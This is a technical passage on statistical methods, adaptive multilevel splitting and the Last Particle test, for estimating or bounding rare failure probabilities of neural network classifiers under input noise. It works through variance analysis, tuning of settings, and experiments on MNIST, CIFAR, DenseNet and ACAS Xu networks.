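If a network's failure probability is exactly zero, the basic algorithm never stops. Suppose the linear classifier has ten pixels with equal weights in u, and the noise on each is uniform between −1 and 1 instead of Gaussian. The largest possible value of u·x is √10, or about 3.16, so if τ is 3.5, the highest possible score is about −0.34. With a tenth of the particles surviving each time, the levels would rise towards −0.34 in smaller and smaller steps and never reach zero.

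Webb and colleagues added the threshold P_min so that the algorithm can stop early. The running estimate is the product of the recorded shares, each of which is at most one, so it can never rise. Once it falls below P_min, the final estimate would be below P_min too, so the algorithm can stop and return zero.

P_min determines how much computation it takes to test a network that never fails. Webb and colleagues set it to e⁻²⁵⁰, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in one experiment. At ρ = 0.1, a run has to pass through 109 levels before its estimate drops that low. Someone who doesn't care about probabilities below 10⁻¹² could stop after about a dozen levels, using roughly a ninth of the computation.

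When the algorithm returns zero, the true failure probability may still be above zero. The 3/N upper bound for a simple Monte Carlo run with no failures requires independent draws, so it does not apply to a zero from AMLS.

### The error under ideal conditions

To find the error of the estimate, begin with the case in which the levels are fixed and the moves are ideal, meaning that they leave each particle completely independent of its starting point. Each recorded share is then a simple Monte Carlo estimate of P_k from N draws. By the formula in the previous section, its relative variance, which is the square of the relative error, is (1 − P_k)/(N P_k). When independent estimates are multiplied together, their relative variances approximately add, as long as they are small. The relative variance of the whole estimate is therefore about

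(1 − P₁)/(N P₁) + (1 − P₂)/(N P₂) + … + (1 − P_K)/(N P_K).

In the linear example, each of the six terms is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. They add up to 0.054, and the square root gives a relative error of about 23%. Multiplying the factors exactly gives 0.055 instead of 0.054. Reducing the error to 10% would take 5,400 particles. With 300 particles, the number Webb and colleagues used on the DenseNet, the relative error would be about 42%, which is still accurate enough to find the order of magnitude.

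Equal factors also minimize the variance in this formula. For a given number of levels, the variance depends on the sum of the terms 1/P_k, whose product is fixed at 1/p. A sum of positive numbers with a fixed product is smallest when the numbers are equal. If we instead spaced the six levels of the linear example evenly in score, 0.79 apart, the first factor would be 0.21 and the last only 0.027, and the last level would contribute almost half of the variance. The relative error would rise from 23% to 28%, and we would need about 45% more particles to bring it back to 23%.

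AMLS gets nearly equal factors without requiring any knowledge of the score's distribution. The variance formula still applies, even though the recorded share is exactly 0.1 at every level except the last, as long as no scores tie. The thresholds vary between runs instead, which causes errors of similar size to those with fixed thresholds. With 1,000 particles, the first threshold on u·x has a standard deviation of about 0.054 around 1.28. If it is one standard deviation too high, only 9.1% of inputs can reach it, but the algorithm still records 10%. With the threshold fixed at 1.28, the true share would be 10%, but the algorithm might record 9% or 11%.

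Cérou and Guyader (2014) proved that, under mild conditions on the score and the moves, adaptive levels give the same variance as the best fixed levels as the number of particles grows. The extra work is sorting the scores, which takes almost no compute compared with thousands of network calls per particle.

Fixed levels make sense when each level has a meaning of its own. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) studies failures in wireless networks and ties its levels to recognisable stages, such as degraded service and failure to recover. The factor for each stage then shows how likely the system is to deteriorate further at that point. A classifier score of −1.03 doesn't correspond to any such stage, so little is lost by using the samples to set the levels.

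Real moves do not mix perfectly. The 2014 paper shows that the sum above is a lower limit for the variance when N is large, and that imperfect mixing adds further terms. López and Azarbahram describe the sum as an engineering approximation that ignores the dependence between stages. In *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2015) proved that the estimate is unbiased, but only if each replacement particle is an exact draw from the distribution above the level.

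### The number of network calls

AMLS makes about N × M × K network calls, plus N for the first draw. The table compares this with the number of calls simple Monte Carlo needs for the same relative error, assuming ideal moves. It covers the linear example and a rarer version with τ = 8.22 and p = 10⁻¹⁶, both with N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1.

| | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 6 | 16 |
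| Relative variance | 0.054 | 0.144 |
| Relative error | 23% | 38% |
| Simple Monte Carlo calls for the same error | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| AMLS calls with M = 100 | 6 × 10⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁶ |
| AMLS calls with M = 1,000 | 6 × 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |

For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, AMLS with 100 moves per level needs 31 times fewer calls than simple Monte Carlo, but with 1,000 moves it needs only three times fewer. For 10⁻¹⁶, it needs about 43 billion times fewer calls with 100 moves and 4.3 billion times fewer with 1,000. At the speed reported for the DenseNet, 5 million calls an hour, simple Monte Carlo would take about four hours for 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 million years for 10⁻¹⁶. AMLS with 1,000 moves would take a little over one hour for 10⁻⁶ and about three hours for 10⁻¹⁶.

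The comparison does not depend on the number of particles. More particles make AMLS more expensive, but simple Monte Carlo then has to match a smaller error. Dividing one cost by the other gives a saving of

ρ / ( (1 − ρ) p M K² ),

or 1/(9pMK²) when ρ is 0.1. The K² arises because each additional level costs another N × M calls and also adds to the variance. With N fixed, the cost of AMLS grows in proportion to log(1/p), as Tit and colleagues described. If the relative error has to stay fixed as well, N must grow with the number of levels, and the cost grows as the square of log(1/p). Keeping the error at 23% for p = 10⁻¹⁶ takes about 2,700 particles and seven times as many calls as for p = 10⁻⁶. Simple Monte Carlo needs ten billion times as many.

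For more common failures, AMLS can need more calls than simple Monte Carlo. With ideal moves and ρ = 0.1, the two methods need the same number of calls at a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ if M is 100, and about 4 × 10⁻⁶ if M is 1,000. Imperfect mixing lowers these probabilities. In the example with p = 10⁻⁶ and M = 1,000, AMLS would save no calls if correlation between particles made the variance about three times the ideal value. At 10⁻¹⁶, AMLS would still need fewer calls than simple Monte Carlo even if the variance were a million times the ideal value, although its estimate would be useless without far more particles.

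Simple Monte Carlo can finish sooner than AMLS even when AMLS needs fewer calls. A computer can process the N particles in parallel, but it has to make each particle's moves in sequence and finish each level before starting the next. With M = 100 and six levels, AMLS needs 600 sequential passes through the network, however many machines are available. A hundred machines that each handle 1,000 inputs at a time could process all 19 million simple Monte Carlo draws in about 190 passes. For the rarer problem, simple Monte Carlo would need about 700 billion passes on the same machines, compared with 1,600 for AMLS.

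## Choosing the settings and checking them on classifiers

The noise distribution and its size ε determine which failure probability AMLS estimates. The other settings, such as the score and the stopping threshold P_min, affect only how accurate the estimate is and how long it takes. Webb and colleagues varied several of them in their experiments when they introduced the method to neural networks, and engineers and statisticians have studied the rest on other problems.

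### The score

AMLS uses scores only to rank the particles and to compare them with a level, so any increasing function of the score that maps zero to zero would produce the same run. Tit and colleagues (2021) allowed a score based on either the logits or the class probabilities. With two classes, these scores rank all inputs identically in exact arithmetic.

They can differ on a computer because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct class leads by about 17 logits, its probability rounds to one, and the wrong class's probability is too small to change the difference between them. The score is then exactly −1, so an input with a lead of 18 logits ties with one that has a lead of 40.

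Such ties can stop AMLS from making progress. If more than 90% of the first particles score −1 and ρ is 0.1, the first level is also −1. Every particle reaches it, so the recorded share is one and the next round starts where the last one did. P_min can't end the run either, because the running estimate never falls. Computing scores from the logits avoids the problem. Ties among failing inputs do no harm. *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* proves that the estimate is unbiased, and the proof requires a continuous distribution of scores only below the failure threshold.

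### The noise distribution and its size

The noise should resemble whatever disturbs the inputs in practice, such as the noise of a particular camera sensor. AMLS works with any distribution that we can sample from and build a suitable Markov chain move for. Unlike uniform noise, Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the failure probability is positive if failing inputs occupy any volume, however far from the image.

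A small change in ε can change the failure probability by orders of magnitude. In 2023, Tit and colleagues used long runs of their own sampler to estimate the failure probability of a small MNIST network. They got about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for uniform noise of size 0.18 and 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ for size 0.15. Reducing the noise by a sixth made failures about 600 million times rarer, and AMLS with ρ = 0.1 would need 16 levels instead of seven.

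Calculating one of these probabilities from the other would be risky. The flat-boundary formula, applied to the result at 0.18, predicts about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 0.15, which is nearly two million times too high. If nobody knows the right noise size, it is better to estimate the probability at several sizes and report all the estimates. Failures at the larger sizes may also be common enough to check those estimates with simple Monte Carlo.

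### A network with known answers

Webb and colleagues first tried AMLS on the six-input collision network from CollisionDetection, a formal verification benchmark with 500 properties that the network should satisfy. The network is small enough for verifiers to determine that 172 of the properties can be violated and the other 328 cannot. For each property, Webb and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the permitted region and ran AMLS with ρ = 0.1, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000.

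AMLS found violations of all 172 properties that can be violated, including the eight that simple Monte Carlo missed with 10¹⁰ draws each. Both methods returned zero for the other 328, which was guaranteed because neither can return a positive estimate without finding a failing input. The eight rare properties are the best evidence for AMLS here, but they show only that it found the failures, because no independent estimate was available to check the probabilities it gave them.

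A typical AMLS run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for simple Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ draws. This comparison overstates the advantage of AMLS on the more common failures, because that many draws give far more precision than most people need. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, AMLS with 1,000 moves per level still needs a third as many calls as simple Monte Carlo. At 10⁻⁵, simple Monte Carlo reaches a 10% error in 0.2 seconds and AMLS is slower. But for failure probabilities below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, simple Monte Carlo would need at least 100 minutes to reach a 10% error.

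### Survival fraction and number of particles

A low survival fraction ρ means fewer levels, but each level's probability is smaller and harder to estimate. A high ρ makes each level easy but requires more of them. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* combines the two effects. For a fixed total number of samples, the relative variance is proportional to

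(1 − ρ) / ( ρ (ln ρ)² ),

if correlation between the samples does not depend on ρ. The expression is smallest near ρ = 0.2. The table shows how many calls other values require for the same relative error, when every particle moves at every level.

| ρ | Approximate levels for p = 10⁻⁶ | Calls relative to ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1.0 |
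| 0.5 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 131 | 6.5 |

Anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is nearly as good as the optimum, so this formula gives little reason to tune ρ carefully.

Webb and colleagues found a stronger reason to prefer low values of ρ. Larger values produced more bias, especially for rarer failures. They found this by rerunning the collision properties with ρ at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, M at 100, 250 and 1,000, and N at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They judged accuracy on the properties with failure probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, for which 10¹⁰ draws give an error below 2%. The number of moves mattered a great deal with ρ at 0.25 or 0.5, but little with ρ at 0.1.

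The bias probably comes from the number of levels. Each new level starts from particles that the previous moves failed to make fully independent, and the errors build up. The bias did not come from using less computation, because at 10⁻⁶ a run with ρ = 0.5 makes over three times as many moves as one with ρ = 0.1. The differences between values of ρ were small compared with those between properties, but large enough for Webb and colleagues to settle on 0.1.

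*Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* proves that, with ideal moves and a large population, replacing one particle at a time gives the lowest variance and requires the least computation. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, about 256 particles replaced this way would match the 23% error of 1,000 particles at ρ = 0.1. The algorithm would generate about 3,500 new particles instead of 6,000. But it would have to generate them one after another, while the version with ρ = 0.1 generates its 6,000 in six batches. The batches are usually much faster on a graphics processor, which evaluates many inputs at once.

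Once ρ is fixed, the number of particles N follows from the precision required. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) gives the rule for ideal moves: for K equal levels and a relative error of r,

N = K(1 − ρ) / (ρ r²).

With ρ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 10⁻¹², a 10% error takes 10,800 particles, while a 30% error takes 1,200. Imperfect mixing raises both numbers.

In the collision experiment, changing N from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference to the average estimate, but it matters for a single run. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, the ideal relative error of one run is 23% with 1,000 particles and 2% with 100,000. Averaging over repeated runs hides most of that difference.

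The computer's memory may also limit N. On the DenseNet, Webb and colleagues used 300 particles because that was the largest batch that fitted. They could have processed a larger population in several batches, but this would have taken longer. Averaging several small runs also reduces random error, but it doesn't remove any bias the runs share. The estimates themselves should be averaged, because averaging their logarithms gives a lower answer, by about 8% when each run has a relative error of 42%.

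### Number of moves

The number of moves needed to make the particles nearly independent depends on the network, the input and how rare the failure is.

Webb and colleagues trained an image classifier with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then used AMLS to estimate the failure probabilities of ten test images at several noise sizes. They used 10,000 particles and ρ = 0.1, and compared the results with those from 5 × 10⁹ simple Monte Carlo draws wherever failures were common enough for that method to measure. Each AMLS estimate took a few minutes.

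On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many pixel values and needed more moves for similar accuracy, so Webb and colleagues used up to 2,000. On both datasets, rarer failures needed more moves.

They then tested the much larger DenseNet on CIFAR-100, with 300 particles and up to 2,000 moves. The estimates agreed with simple Monte Carlo where the two could be compared, but 5 million simple Monte Carlo draws are precise only for probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Throughout that range, simple Monte Carlo needs less computation than splitting with 1,000 or more moves per level. On the two smaller networks, 5 × 10⁹ draws extend the comparison down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

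For rarer failures, the evidence for AMLS was indirect. Estimates changed less and less as M increased, varied little over 30 runs, and followed a smooth curve as the noise shrank. A bias that grows slightly with every level would also produce a smooth curve and could be similar in every run. The levelling-off with M is better evidence because M is the setting most likely to cause the bias, but it doesn't rule out a region of failures that none of the runs reached. Tit and colleagues later found that the same code could greatly underestimate the probability of rare failures when M was small.

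The networks were also small: the DenseNet has about two million parameters, and Tit and colleagues called ImageNet networks with 3.4 million and 11 million parameters rather lightweight. A larger network slows each call, which is easy to allow for, but its effect on mixing is hard to predict. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image.

A thousand moves per level may not be necessary. Engineers often make only one move between the samples they count. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* describes a version of subset simulation in which each of 100 survivors starts a chain of ten inputs, and all 1,000 inputs count towards the next level. This takes about 900 calls per level, compared with a million for Webb and colleagues' version with 1,000 particles and 1,000 moves.

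The penalty for using such similar inputs is a factor 1 + γ in the variance of each level, where

γ = 2 × Σ (1 − i/n) r(i), for i = 1, …, n − 1.

Here n is the length of the chain and r(i) is the correlation between two inputs i moves apart, where each input counts as 1 if it reaches the next level and 0 otherwise. With n = 10, γ cannot exceed 9, so the variance is at most ten times the ideal value. By this calculation, using a thousand moves per level seems to waste computation.

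However, the formula assumes that different chains are unrelated. If the moves are small, the survivors at one level may be near-copies of the same particle from an earlier level, and after several levels the whole population may descend from a few ancestors. A large M guards against this. It makes sense to increase M until the average estimate stops changing, then use the remaining computation for more particles.

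### Size of each move

Webb and colleagues aim to accept 23.4% of proposals, a target that comes from a theoretical result about a random walk in many dimensions. The theory assumes a smooth distribution with independent and identically distributed coordinates. As the number of dimensions d grows, the best step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the best acceptance rate approaches 23.4%, and the number of moves needed to mix grows in proportion to d.

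The acceptance rate doesn't need to match the target exactly. In the examples reviewed in *The Random Walk Metropolis* (2010), the best rate was between 20% and 30% for six or more dimensions, and nearby rates worked nearly as well.

Uniform noise breaks the smoothness assumption because its density drops abruptly to zero at the faces of the box. Neal, Roberts and Yuen (2012), in *Optimal scaling of random walk Metropolis algorithms with discontinuous target densities*, found that the best acceptance rate for such densities is 13.5%. The best step size shrinks as 1/d, and the number of moves needed grows as d². Steps must be this small because a proposal fails if even one pixel leaves the box, and among thousands of pixels, some are always close to an edge.

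Aiming for a 23.4% acceptance rate in a box still gives 91% of the best possible speed, according to their formula. But even the best possible speed is low. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ideal step changes each pixel's noise by at most 0.13% of its range. After 2,000 proposals, a typical pixel has drifted by only about 1.2% of its range, even without any rejections for falling below the level. For an MNIST image, the drift after 1,000 proposals is about 3.4%.

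This calculation applies to a walk that rejects the whole proposal whenever a pixel leaves the box. There are two simple ways to avoid rejecting the whole proposal. One is the coordinate-by-coordinate move that engineers use in subset simulation. A pixel that would leave the box keeps its old value while the others change, and a single network call checks the score of the new image. For this move, *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* recommends an acceptance rate between 30% and 50%. In two test problems with 1,000 dimensions and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the best step sizes reduced the relative error by about a fifth compared with an untuned step. Steps that were too small did more harm than steps that were too large.

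The other way is to generate uniform noise from Gaussian noise, as Tit and colleagues do. For each pixel, draw a standard Gaussian number g and set the noise to

ε(2Φ(g) − 1),

which is uniform between −ε and ε. The particle is now the list of g values, so the Gaussian move described earlier can change it without ever leaving the box. The algorithm rejects a proposal only if its score falls below the level.

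In the linear example, the number of pixels then has no effect on the acceptance rate. With a step size of σ = 0.5, each accepted move multiplies the old noise by 0.89 before adding new noise. After 20 accepted moves, the correlation with the starting noise is only about 0.1 in every direction parallel to the boundary. At an acceptance rate of 17%, those 20 moves take about 120 proposals. Real networks have curved boundaries and may need many more, but it seems wise to remove the difficulty caused by the box before spending compute on a larger M.

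Webb and colleagues chose a random walk for its simplicity and suggested that moves guided by the network's gradient could mix faster. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses gradient-guided moves.

### When to stop

P_min should be well below the smallest probability that would affect a decision. If the acceptable limit is 10⁻⁹ and P_min is also 10⁻⁹, a run that slightly underestimates a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ may report zero. Setting P_min to 10⁻¹² leaves some room for error. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 particles and 1,000 moves, this adds three levels, or 3 million calls. The algorithm makes all of these calls only when the estimate falls to 10⁻¹².

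Webb and colleagues set P_min far lower, at e⁻²⁵⁰, to follow a network during robustness training. They first trained a small convolutional network on MNIST normally for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then trained it for another 100 epochs with Wong and Kolter's method. This method calculates an outer bound on everything the network could output for inputs in a box around each image, and training reduces the worst error within that bound. They increased the box's size from 0.01 to 0.1 during the first 50 of these epochs. At several points during training, they estimated the failure probabilities of 50 test images under uniform noise of sizes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

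At size 0.1, most images were already robust before the special training began. At 0.2, the training made failures rarer. At 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 epochs, so training against small changes eventually made the network worse at handling large ones. Robustness also varied widely between images, and one was still not robust at size 0.1 when training ended.

Wong and Kolter's calculation can also certify that no input in a box fails, which allows a comparison with AMLS. The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on the share that are robust, because the calculation may fail to certify some robust images. The share for which AMLS returns zero is an upper bound, because AMLS cannot find a failure around a robust image. This upper bound holds even if the AMLS estimates are inaccurate. Lowering P_min can tighten it, but only if the moves can reach the remaining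 failures.

The certificates required so much memory that Webb and colleagues could not compute them at size 0.1 before epoch 32, or at sizes 0.2 and 0.3 at all. They could therefore see the decline at 0.3 only with AMLS. Simple Monte Carlo can't confirm probabilities anywhere near e⁻²⁵⁰. For failures that rare, the comparison between epochs depends on the moves mixing about equally well in each version of the network.

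## Testing whether the failure probability is below a limit

A manufacturer may only need to know whether a network fails less often than once in ten billion inputs, not the exact rate. In 2021, Tit and colleagues built a test for this that can run with two particles and a few thousand network calls. As the limit shrinks, the computation this test needs grows far more slowly than that of the simple Monte Carlo test by Baluta and colleagues, described earlier.

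### Replacing the lowest-scoring particle

The test uses the version of splitting that Guyader and colleagues introduced in 2011, which Tit and colleagues call Last Particle. The user chooses the number of particles N, the limit p_c and an error level α. The error level is the largest acceptable chance of passing a network whose failure probability is p_c or more. These three numbers determine a step limit m, calculated below. The algorithm then runs as follows.

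1. Draw N particles independently from the input distribution.
2. Find the particle with the lowest score. Its score becomes the new level.
3. If this level is above zero, every particle is a failure. Stop and reject the network.
4. If this was the m-th level, stop and pass the network.
5. Otherwise discard the lowest particle, copy one of the others at random, and apply a fixed number of Markov chain moves to the copy, refusing any proposal that does not score above the level. Return to step 2.

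A network with no failing inputs always passes the test, because no particle can score above zero. When the test rejects a network, it also returns N failing inputs that anyone can check. These inputs prove that the network can fail, but not that its failure probability is above the limit.

### Why the levels follow a Poisson process

To choose m, we need to know how many levels a run will set before it reaches failure. For any score ℓ, define its rarity as

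Λ(ℓ) = −ln P(s(X) > ℓ).

A score has a rarity of 2.3 if one input in ten exceeds it, and 23.03 if one in ten billion does. The failure threshold, a score of zero, has rarity ln(1/p), where p is the failure probability.

Suppose the scores have a continuous distribution. The share of all inputs that score higher than a randomly drawn input is then equally likely to be any number between zero and one, just as a randomly chosen pupil is equally likely to have any percentile rank. The input's rarity is minus the logarithm of this share, so it follows the exponential distribution with mean one. The rarities of the first N particles are independent, so they all exceed x with probability (e^(−x))ᴺ = e^(−Nx). The smallest of them, which is the rarity of the first level, is therefore exponential with mean 1/N.

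After the algorithm discards the lowest particle, we know only that the others lie above the first level. An exponential variable known to exceed some value a has the same distribution as a plus a new exponential variable with the same mean. Each remaining particle's rarity therefore exceeds that of the first level by a new exponential amount, and so does the replacement's if it is drawn independently from the inputs above that level. The gap in rarity between the first and second levels is then again exponential with mean 1/N and independent of the first gap. The same argument applies to every later gap.

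Guyader and colleagues proved that the rarities of the levels are the arrival times of a Poisson process of rate N, so the gaps between them are independent and exponential with mean 1/N. This holds for any number of pixels and any shape of the failure region. The number of levels below zero, J, is the number of arrivals before ln(1/p), so it has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). With two particles and a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a run sets 46 levels on average before both particles fail, with a standard deviation of 6.8.

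### From the limit to a number of steps

The network passes if the m-th level is still below zero, which happens with probability

Pr(pass) = (1/(m − 1)!) ∫ tᵐ⁻¹ e⁻ᵗ dt, from t = 0 to t = N ln(1/p).

Tit and colleagues print tᵐ in place of tᵐ⁻¹, but their table of step limits agrees with tᵐ⁻¹. For N = 2 and p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, a network exactly at the limit passes with probability 1.01% if m is 63 and 0.71% if m is 64. The smallest m that keeps this probability below α = 0.01 is therefore 64, as in their table, whereas the printed formula would give 63.

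Stricter requirements add few steps. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 raises m from 56 to 69. Lowering the limit from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ at α = 0.01 raises m from 64 to 167. A network that fails more often than the limit allows is less likely to pass than one exactly at the limit, because its runs reach failure in fewer steps. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, ten times the limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the chance of passing is 0.07%.

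The error level α bounds the chance that a network at or above the limit will pass, not the chance that a network which has passed is at or above the limit. Suppose a company tests 1,000 networks, of which 990 are exactly at the limit and ten never fail. If about seven of the 990 pass along with the ten, roughly 40% of the passes are wrong, even though the test met its guarantee.

### The price of two particles

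With only two particles, J varies so much that the test rejects many networks whose failure probability is well below the limit. At p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 0.01, the test has a 46% chance of rejecting a network whose failure probability is 10⁻¹⁴, one ten-thousandth of the limit. The table gives the failure probability at which a network has a 90% chance of passing, calculated from the formula above.

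| Particles | Step limit m | Failure probability for a 90% chance of passing | Factor below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 267 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 330 |
| 20 | 512 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 56 |

Simple Monte Carlo gives the same 99% confidence if 46 billion draws produce no failures. A network whose failure probability is 44 times below the limit has a 90% chance of such a run. With 20 particles, Last Particle is nearly as discriminating and takes 512 replacements, or about 20,000 network calls if each replacement uses 40 moves.

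Tit and colleagues see little harm in the extra rejections. They treat the test as a substitute for formal verification, which rejects a network for a single failing input, so they don't consider it a mistake to reject one that fails once in 10¹⁴ inputs. They also ran an idealised experiment with Gaussian noise and a linear score, which let them draw each replacement exactly. With a limit of 10⁻³⁰, the test took 167 calls with two particles and 1,470 with twenty. With two particles, it was also less likely to pass networks with failure probabilities just below the limit, which they counted as an advantage.

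That argument does not help a manufacturer whose tolerance really is 10⁻¹⁰. Such a user wants good networks to pass, so it is worth running eight times as many steps to reduce the necessary margin from a factor of 1.5 million to 56. The difference is even larger at a limit of 10⁻³⁰, where a 90% chance of passing requires a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰ with two particles and 10⁻³³ with twenty.

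### Estimates from the same algorithm

Last Particle can also estimate the failure probability if it runs until every particle fails, with no step limit. Each step discards one particle in N, so the estimate after J levels is

p̂ = (1 − 1/N)ᴶ.

Since J is Poisson, its mean and variance follow directly. For a Poisson variable with mean λ, the average of aᴶ is e^(λ(a − 1)). Setting a = 1 − 1/N and λ = N ln(1/p) gives exactly p, so the estimate is unbiased. Setting a = (1 − 1/N)² gives the average of p̂², and from that a relative variance of

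p^(−1/N) − 1.

For large N this is close to ln(1/p)/N. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, a relative error of 10% takes about 2,300 particles and 53,000 replacements.

With two particles, the relative variance at the same failure probability is about 100,000, so the relative error is about 32,000%. A typical run sets 46 levels and returns 2⁻⁴⁶, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is 7,000 times too low. The average over many runs is still correct because about one run in 7,500 reaches failure within 23 levels and returns a far larger estimate. These runs contribute more than half of the average. The test avoids this problem because it only compares J with m, and J has a relative spread of 15%.

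Several small runs can give a useful estimate if we add their counts. Sums of independent Poisson variables are Poisson, so the total count from ten two-particle runs has the same distribution as the count from one twenty-particle run, with mean 20 ln(1/p). The pooled estimate, (1 − 1/20) raised to the total count, has a relative error of about 150% at p = 10⁻¹⁰. Averaging the ten separate estimates would give a relative error of about 10,000%.

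Pooling also lets the runs proceed on different machines, although each run still makes its replacements one after another. Tit and colleagues test several images at once to make better use of a graphics processor, and *Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) develops a parallel form of multilevel splitting. However, small separate populations depend more on good moves. With two particles, for example, each replacement has to start from the only survivor.

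The Poisson law can also be used to estimate the score that an input exceeds with a given probability, which shows how close the network comes to failing. For a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and 100 particles, the expected number of levels up to that score is 2,303, with a standard deviation of 48. Guyader and colleagues derive a 95% confidence interval for the score, which here runs from the 2,208th level to the 2,397th. If both levels are well below zero, the network meets the limit by a wide margin, which a pass/fail result would not show.

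Guyader and colleagues checked the theory on a detector for digital watermarks, hidden marks that identify a file's owner. The detector raises a false alarm when a random vector of 20 Gaussian numbers points almost exactly along a secret direction, and a formula gives the probability as 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. They made 20 moves per replacement and repeated the estimate 100 times for each population size. The measured errors matched the theory with as few as ten particles. They also ran a version that keeps 75% of the particles at each level, and its errors matched its own formula only with 500 or more. They describe the watermark problem as extremely regular and expect the method to work less smoothly on others.

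### Moving a particle without leaving the box

The Poisson law requires each replacement to be an independent draw from the inputs above the level. *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* calls this assumption "a severe limitation" in practice. Tit and colleagues approximate the draw by repeating the Gaussian moves described earlier. Each move adds fresh noise of step size σ to the input, which raises the variance of each coordinate from 1 to 1 + σ², then divides the result by √(1 + σ²) to return the variance to 1.

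For uniform noise, the algorithm stores a Gaussian number g for each pixel and converts it to noise with the formula given earlier, ε(2Φ(g) − 1). (The 2021 paper prints Φ⁻¹ by mistake, and Tit and colleagues give the correct formula in their 2023 paper.)

The conversion shortens the steps near the edge of the box. With σ = 0.5, a pixel with no noise typically moves by about 0.35ε in either direction. A pixel at 0.99ε typically lands between 0.94ε and 0.994ε.

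Other distributions have their own conversions. For noise spread uniformly through a ball of radius ε in n dimensions, Tit and colleagues draw n + 2 Gaussian numbers, divide each by the Euclidean norm of all n + 2, keep the first n and multiply them by ε. For noise that is correlated between coordinates, engineers use the more elaborate Rosenblatt and Nataf transformations. In every case the network's score becomes a function of the Gaussian numbers, and the same move works on them.

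The step size σ still needs tuning. Tit and colleagues adjust it during the run to keep the rejection rate steady. Guyader and colleagues suggest reducing it by 10% whenever fewer than a fifth of the proposals succeed, but they kept it at 0.3 throughout the watermark problem. The false-alarm region in that problem has a tiny probability, but it is still about five step sizes wide at the distance from the origin where most of the vectors lie. Guyader and colleagues call this the "blessing of dimensionality".

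### When the moves fail

Tit and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the proposal, the levels approach the Poisson law exponentially fast as the number of moves per replacement grows. The speed depends on the network and the level, so a user can't work out from the theorem whether 40 moves are enough. With a fixed number of moves, the test still targets α but no longer guarantees it.

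The test can pass a network because the algorithm rejected every proposed move. Suppose there are two particles and the algorithm rejects every proposal for the new copy. The two particles are then identical, and their shared score becomes the next level. The algorithm discards one and copies the other. If it again rejects every proposal, the level stays the same but the step count still rises by one. If this continues, the count will reach m and the network will pass, whatever its true failure probability. It therefore makes sense to record how many replacements accepted no moves, and to distrust a pass when there are many.

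Moves that work poorly can also make the estimate too low. In 2023, Tit and colleagues used the same Gaussian move in a related estimator. They tested it on a photograph that MobileNetV2, a small ImageNet network, misclassifies with probability 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ under noise. With ten moves per level, the estimates were clearly too low.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues studied a prototype made of 45 small networks, each with five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Tit and colleagues tested five properties on each network, 225 cases in all, using two particles, 40 moves per replacement and a failure probability limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. They compared the results with those from ERAN, a verification tool that they ran in an exact mode with a time limit of 600 seconds.

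| | ERAN certified | ERAN did not certify | ERAN reached no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Particle passed | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Last Particle rejected | 0 | 103 | 4 |

Last Particle passed all 107 cases that ERAN certified, as it must if those properties hold. It was also faster than ERAN on four of the five properties. Last Particle rejected four cases where ERAN reached no decision, and for each it found inputs that violate the property.

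The nine cases that Last Particle passed but ERAN did not certify are harder to interpret. Tit and colleagues count them as errors of their own test and attribute them to a limit that was too high. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain them.

The results of Katz and colleagues make the comparison less certain. For the properties they numbered one to five, their verifier proved that the property held in 127 combinations of network and property, compared with ERAN's 107. If both groups had encoded these properties identically, at most 98 of the 225 cases could be violated, but Last Particle found violations in 107. The encodings probably differed, so the earlier proofs cannot show which tool was right in the nine disputed cases.

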